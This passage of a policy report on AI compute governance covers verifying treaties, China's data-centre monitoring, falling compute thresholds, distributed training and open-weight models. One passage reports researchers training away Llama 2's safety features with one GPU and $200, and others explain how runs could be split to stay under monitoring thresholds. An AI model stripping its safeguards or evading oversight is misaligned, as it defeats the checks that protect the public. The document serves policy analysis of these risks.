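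Verifying how companies have used their chips is the least developed step. Companies would need to prove what they had done without giving their models or data to a rival. The same calculation can come out slightly differently on different machines, so inspectors would have to tell harmless differences from cheating. They would also need to know that the records covered every chip at all times.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches to verification. One uses security features inside the chips, two attach separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the tools.

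| Step | Could it work today? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring sites | Yes | Countries can lie or leave sites out |
| Satellite and power data | Yes, for very large sites | Small sites, and what the chips are doing |
| Inspections | Yes, if countries allow them | Secret sites |
| Chip inventories | Partly | Smuggled chips and incomplete old records |
| Tests of what was run | Only in research | Secrecy, and chips left out of the records |

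With today's methods, two countries could probably agree to limit the number and size of large data centres and catch major violations. They could not yet reliably verify compliance with rules on how declared data centres are used. Until they can, a treaty might have to rely on cruder limits, such as a cap on how many chips can be linked by fast cables, which inspectors could check. Such a cap would slow large training runs but might not prevent them, since developers keep getting better at training over slow connections.

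### How China's monitoring would affect these checks

China could probably prepare its declaration quickly. Inspectors could check the national platform's totals and detailed local records like Xiamen's against electricity data and their own counts. A false hourly record of thousands of chips would be hard to keep consistent.

The United States is less prepared because it has no federal register of large clusters. The government would first have to collect the information from companies. Chinese negotiators could reasonably object to opening their country's data centres while the US government couldn't say what was in American ones.

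However, China would be supplying the data used to check its own compliance. The government could edit the records before sharing them, and its influence over data centres may help it hide a site. The monitoring also misses some facilities, such as private clusters, so foreign inspectors would still need to visit sites.

Beijing might also want to keep the data secret for reasons unrelated to breaking the agreement. A full inventory would reveal how many smuggled NVIDIA chips China has and which companies use them. American officials could use this information to prosecute the sellers and tighten export controls. The two governments might have to agree on an amnesty for older chips, or let a neutral body hold the details and report only violations.

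Chinese companies also train models abroad. A cluster they rent in Malaysia would appear in Malaysia's declaration, if Malaysia signed, but not on the Chinese platform. The agreement would therefore need to cover the countries that host rented chips and specify whether the host or the developer's home government must report a training run.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to broker an international agreement on AI during its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out the plan on 30 November. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the "Manchester Compact" would have four guardrails:

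1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI is used for good, in areas such as science and medicine, and kept away from people who would misuse it.

None of the guardrails mentions compute. The announcement discusses data centres only in connection with Britain's cyber security bill. It proposes no limit on training runs, no register of large sites and no inspection of chips. The experts in the third guardrail would check developers. Their checks could reveal a great deal about a company that cooperates, but would not uncover a secret data centre.

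The first guardrail could still lead to rules on compute, because people can step in only if someone can stop the machines. Countries could promise, for instance, to name an official who can have a data centre shut down at any hour and to answer urgent requests from one another. Peru would benefit from such a promise, but it isn't in the G20. Neither are the UAE, Malaysia and Taiwan, which matter much more to the supply and location of AI chips.

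The G20's main advantage over the Carnegie coalition is that it includes both the United States and China. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham presents Britain as an honest broker. He has opened the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute to other countries, which makes that offer somewhat more credible.

Agreement will be difficult. The obstacles include American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable, according to Enikos, a Greek news site summarising a Politico report. Burnham has put the international agreement ahead of a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so slow talks could delay the law too.

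The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. These could include a shared format for declaring large data centres, the step that needs the least new technology. Countries could start with sites above 100 MW. Satellites can already find these, so declaring them would reveal little secret information.

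## What control over compute misses and what it puts at risk

A register of data centres above 100 MW would help prevent an AI disaster only if dangerous AI needs data centres that large and governments can be trusted with power over them. Both assumptions are weaker than supporters of compute governance would like, and measures that make up for weakness in the first tend to undermine the second.

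### Falling compute needs

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training compute, through better algorithms and better data. Nobody knows the rate precisely. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F and on b, the quality of the methods behind it:

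C = k × ln F + b

They estimated k, the benefit of extra compute, from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because a family's models share one training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so each year the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of:

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The three families gave very different values of k, so the true factor could be anywhere from 1 (no improvement) to 50. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the truth lies between 2 and 50. At the high end, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* implies that compute needs halve every two months.

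Suppose a law sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP because models trained with that much compute are just dangerous enough to regulate. If compute needs fall by a factor of g each year, then after t years a developer can train an equally capable model with:

10²⁶ ÷ gᵗ FLOP

The last two columns give the H100s needed to finish that smaller run in 90 days at 40% utilisation, and their power:

| Yearly gain (g) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | H100s after 3 years | Power |
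|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 4,000 | 5.6 MW |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 | 0.2 MW |
| 10 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10²³ | 32 | 0.045 MW |

If efficiency improves tenfold each year, a run that once took 32,000 H100s and a 45 MW site would need only four servers three years later. Satellites would not find them, and a cloud provider would have little reason to notice the customer.

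Governments could keep lowering the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the European Commission can change the EU's figure without a full vote of Parliament, and Sastry and colleagues recommend a review at least once a year. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a threshold that is right in January is ten times too high by the end of December. After three years the law would have to cover runs of 10²³ FLOP, which is less than the largest standard award on Britain's public machines, so it would regulate university researchers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

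Erosion may be slower for small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the biggest improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. For runs of about 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware. For runs of 10²³ FLOP, Epoch AI calculates that the results imply a gain of about 2.2 times a year, which would put the example near the top row of the table. However, this figure is an extrapolation, because the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP. They also left out better data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the progress.

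Some of that better data comes from other models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's ability with 3% of the training compute. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used large numbers of fraudulent accounts to distil its models. Distillation requires a large model, so control over the biggest training runs would still matter. But distillation also lets a developer with few chips benefit from a cluster that it could not rent itself.

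*Beyond Training* (2026) lists four other ways a developer can stay below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model that someone else has trained, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and giving a finished model more compute each time it answers. The last needs no extra training. The laws the paper reviews count only training compute and set no requirements for inference. California's SB 27 would begin to close this gap, since its cap includes the compute that companies use to run AI agents for research.

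Some dangerous models take relatively little compute to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ FLOP. A similar model built to design pathogens would be far below any general threshold. To address this, the revoked American order set a lower threshold for biological models, but that approach works only for dangers that lawmakers have thought of.

### Training in many places

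A large training run can be spread across several buildings. Usually, groups of chips each train a copy of the model on part of the data, and the copies exchange updates so that they stay the same. These exchanges used to need extremely fast links. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes newer methods that need far less communication, often up to 500 times less.

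More recently, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) calculated the bandwidth needed between two data centres to keep their chips busy 90% of the time. In one scenario, the standard method needed 183 gigabits per second and the new method needed 3. Compressing the updates reduced this to 0.75, which would fit on a single one-gigabit line. However, the calculation used a model with 5 billion parameters, and training a frontier model would require sending many more updates.

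Kryś and colleagues separate two situations that policymakers often confuse. The first is distributed training, in which one company coordinates a training run across several sites. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way, as Google did Gemini 1.5, and power shortages will probably make the practice more common. A government can still order the company to stop, but the run is harder to detect from outside and harder for a host country to end alone. For example, a 45 MW run split evenly across ten sites uses 4.5 MW at each, below the 10 MW at which Britain's bill would cover a company's own data centre.

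In decentralised training, many people contribute machines and nobody is in charge. The start-ups Prime Intellect and Nous Research have trained models of around 10 billion parameters using GPUs on different continents, connected over the ordinary internet. The GPUs training one of these models, INTELLECT-1, exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, so a provider looking for the steady traffic of a normal training run could easily miss it. If such a network had no central server, there would be nobody officials could order to stop the training, and other machines could replace any they seized.

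No network is fully decentralised yet, and the models trained this way have done worse on tests than others of similar size. Spreading out a training run doesn't reduce the total compute it needs. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead, because they can adopt the same methods and still have far more chips. For the next few years, distributed training by a known company is probably the more important problem.

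### Models that anyone can download

Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the number at a few GPUs, and the weights of the leading open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, a government would have to watch every small cluster in the world to stop people from running the model.

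It is hard to prove that a model has been deleted, even if it was never published. Training spreads copies over many chips, and developers save versions along the way. If two governments agreed to destroy a dangerous model, neither could be sure that the other had done so. Barnett, who works at MIRI, concludes that it would be far easier never to train such a model.

Safety measures in an open-weight model are easy to remove. Sastry and colleagues describe researchers who trained away the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 with one GPU and $200. The altered model answered most requests for harmful information. A model could pass every safety test before release, and its developer would still have no influence over what people did with it afterwards.

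Several sources estimate how far open-weight models are behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked for the first public closed model to match the score of the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 3 December 2026 that was Claude Fable 5.1, which had reached the score 93 days earlier. Epoch AI uses a different index of general ability and averages the gap since January. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looks only at hacking and related skills, where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led the open models.

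| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

### How much time large clusters buy

Defenders of compute governance reply that the newest abilities still appear first in the largest clusters, and the evidence supports them. If the compute used to train leading models keeps growing fivefold a year, a developer that trains with 10²⁶ FLOP today will use about 1.25 × 10²⁸ in three years. Training on that scale in 90 days would take about 230,000 of NVIDIA's Rubin chips and 570 MW of power. A government would find such a site hard to overlook, even if four servers could by then reproduce today's model.

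The lead in time is much smaller than the lead in hardware. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If better methods cut compute needs tenfold a year and there were no other way to catch up, a company with a tenth of the compute would be about a year behind, but the measured lags are three to seven months. Distillation may well account for part of the difference, though total spending is only a rough guide to the size of one training run.

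If a new closed model could help criminals break into power stations, utilities would have perhaps half a year to repair their systems before anyone could download a model as good at hacking. The true gap may be longer, because the estimates start when a closed model goes on sale, and Raschka notes that companies may have had models with the same scores in private before then. A government that saw test results during development could also use that earlier time, for instance to build the defences that Sastry and colleagues recommend.

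Half a year is enough time to fix many software flaws but not to develop and stockpile a vaccine. A government that wants more time has to delay the publication of weights, which it can do through its authority over the developer, however large or small the cluster. Control over chips supports this by helping officials find the developer in time and letting them withhold chips if the developer refuses.

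Barnett warns that this window could close without anyone noticing. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or which model will be the first able to improve AI without human help. He therefore wants governments to act early by tracking existing chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places and requiring that new chips work only after their location is verified.

### What governments could do with the power

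Several of Barnett's remedies would extend control to more people. He suggests restricting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips, so that they rent from large cloud providers instead. If distributed training improved, governments could lower the size threshold for monitoring and ask internet companies to look for suspicious data transfers. He thinks governments would probably also have to restrict some research to hold back AI for more than a few months, and might track researchers and interview them regularly. A government with these powers could do great harm even if no AI escaped control.

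Surveillance is the most immediate danger. Records of who rents chips, when and for what purpose can reveal a company's next product or a newspaper's investigation. Xiamen's platform already collects customers' names and hourly use. Sastry and colleagues point out that a central store of such records would also attract thieves. Rivals could learn from a leak how much compute a model took to build, which would help them copy it and might make the race between developers worse.

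A government could also use its control over compute against opponents. If it can cut off customers that endanger the public, it could cut off a human rights group by claiming that the group is a danger. The clearest warning is in China, where rules already require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Wang also cites an Australian study that found China using language models in minority languages to deepen surveillance of ethnic minorities. This evidence concerns the state's use of AI and its restrictions on model output, and doesn't show officials withholding chips from dissidents. But Jiangxi province already refuses compute vouchers to organisations on a government blacklist, and officials could add names to such a list for political reasons.

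Favouritism is already common, including in democracies. The American licence exemption for companies headquartered in the US and China's rule that subsidised data centres use Chinese chips have little to do with safety. Large developers may also persuade officials to write rules that only large developers can afford to follow. Sastry and colleagues list this among the risks of concentrating power over compute, along with the suppression of dissent and bad economic decisions.

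The most important danger for AI safety is that a state might use its control over compute to develop AI faster. A government that can ration compute can give most of it to one national project. Barnett thinks states might stockpile chips before a global ban to continue developing AI in secret, and might refuse to let anyone count the chips in their military data centres. The state would then be regulating itself, whereas a private company at least has an outside regulator, however weak.

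### How far the safeguards go

Rules on computing intrude least on ordinary people when they apply only to very large amounts of it. Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022 data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. A rule that covers only these chips, and only customers who rent enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, affects very few people. In early 2024 that much computing cost at least $100 million. However, this protection weakens if the threshold is lowered as the computing needed for a given capability falls. If that need fell tenfold a year and the price of computing stayed the same, a rule that tracked the same capability would reach customers spending $100,000 after three years. Lawmakers would then have to choose between missing dangerous runs and monitoring thousands of small companies.

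Privacy-preserving checks could make that choice easier. In principle, a chip could report a single yes or no on whether a job had followed the rules, and reveal nothing else about it. Inspectors of nuclear warheads use a similar idea, called an information barrier, to confirm what they need to know without learning the design. If such checks worked reliably, they would address much of the worry about surveillance and leaks. But a government could also use them to enforce a bad rule, such as a ban on training models on certain political texts.

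Courts are the best protection against arbitrary shutdowns if judges are independent and see the real evidence. They can review an emergency order within days, after officials have acted, as the British shutdown clause proposed. They are less useful against a quiet refusal to grant a licence or renew a contract, because officials can blame the refusal on a shortage. Courts also offer little protection in countries where judges rarely rule against the leadership.

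Independent audits can expose favouritism if the auditors publish who received compute, who didn't and why. Sastry and colleagues also propose inspectors inside the regulator, protection for whistleblowers and public reports. These measures work best when they cover officials as well as companies, but the audits Illinois will require from 2028 examine only developers.

These safeguards do little to restrain a state that is racing others to develop AI, because governments tend to exempt their own militaries from them. Only other states have both the motive and the means to check on such a state. Barnett sees a precedent in the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear forces although they deeply distrusted each other. Until there is a similar treaty for AI, a government that gains more control over compute at home may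 make its rivals more afraid of it, and so more likely to rush their own AI development.

### Private owners or the state

The best argument for leaving compute in private hands is that it keeps power divided. Several companies compete to rent out chips, so a customer turned away by one can go to another. None of them has an army or a police force, and a government can fine or prosecute them. Sastry and colleagues found little sign that cloud providers were using their position for political ends. People who can get chips and models without permission also make things that no ministry or large company would have paid for. Mozilla gives the example of a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Kryś and colleagues add that models owned by their users could keep people and countries from depending on a few providers.

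Mozilla's enthusiasm is unsurprising, since it has campaigned for open software for decades, but the examples are real. The argument is weaker for the most advanced AI, where a few companies own or rent most of the machines and a small broadcaster could never afford to compete.

Supporters of state control argue that a company can pay compensation for an ordinary accident but not for a pandemic, so the law has to prevent one. They add that competition discourages any developer from slowing down alone, even one that thinks it should. A government can make all its companies slow down together, and only governments can negotiate the same limits with other countries. Supporters also argue that governments are more accountable because voters can remove them but can't remove a company's board.

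Supporters of compute controls can also point to uranium, which governments have tracked for decades from mines to enrichment plants through licences, inspections and careful record-keeping. Nuclear power has continued, few countries have built nuclear bombs, and no terrorist has used one. Sastry and colleagues think the controls deserve some of the credit, but see an important difference. A bomb design is of little use without the nuclear material, whereas someone who downloads a model's weights can skip training, the most expensive step.

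Both sides have a good case. To make data centres safer, a government needs to know about the largest training runs and be able to stop one, but it doesn't need to own the data centres. Companies would keep the machines and choose their customers. This would keep most of the benefits of private ownership and give officials much less power than rationing every chip would. It would miss small runs and published models, which governments would have to address through rules on release and better defences.

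The hardest disagreement is over when to create the power to control compute. Barnett wants governments to build that capacity before they are sure they need it, because waiting until then may be too late. People who fear the state more than AI will object that this creates a permanent power for an emergency that may never come. Lawmakers could partly address both concerns by making the power expire every two years unless they vote to renew it, and by requiring a published record of each use.
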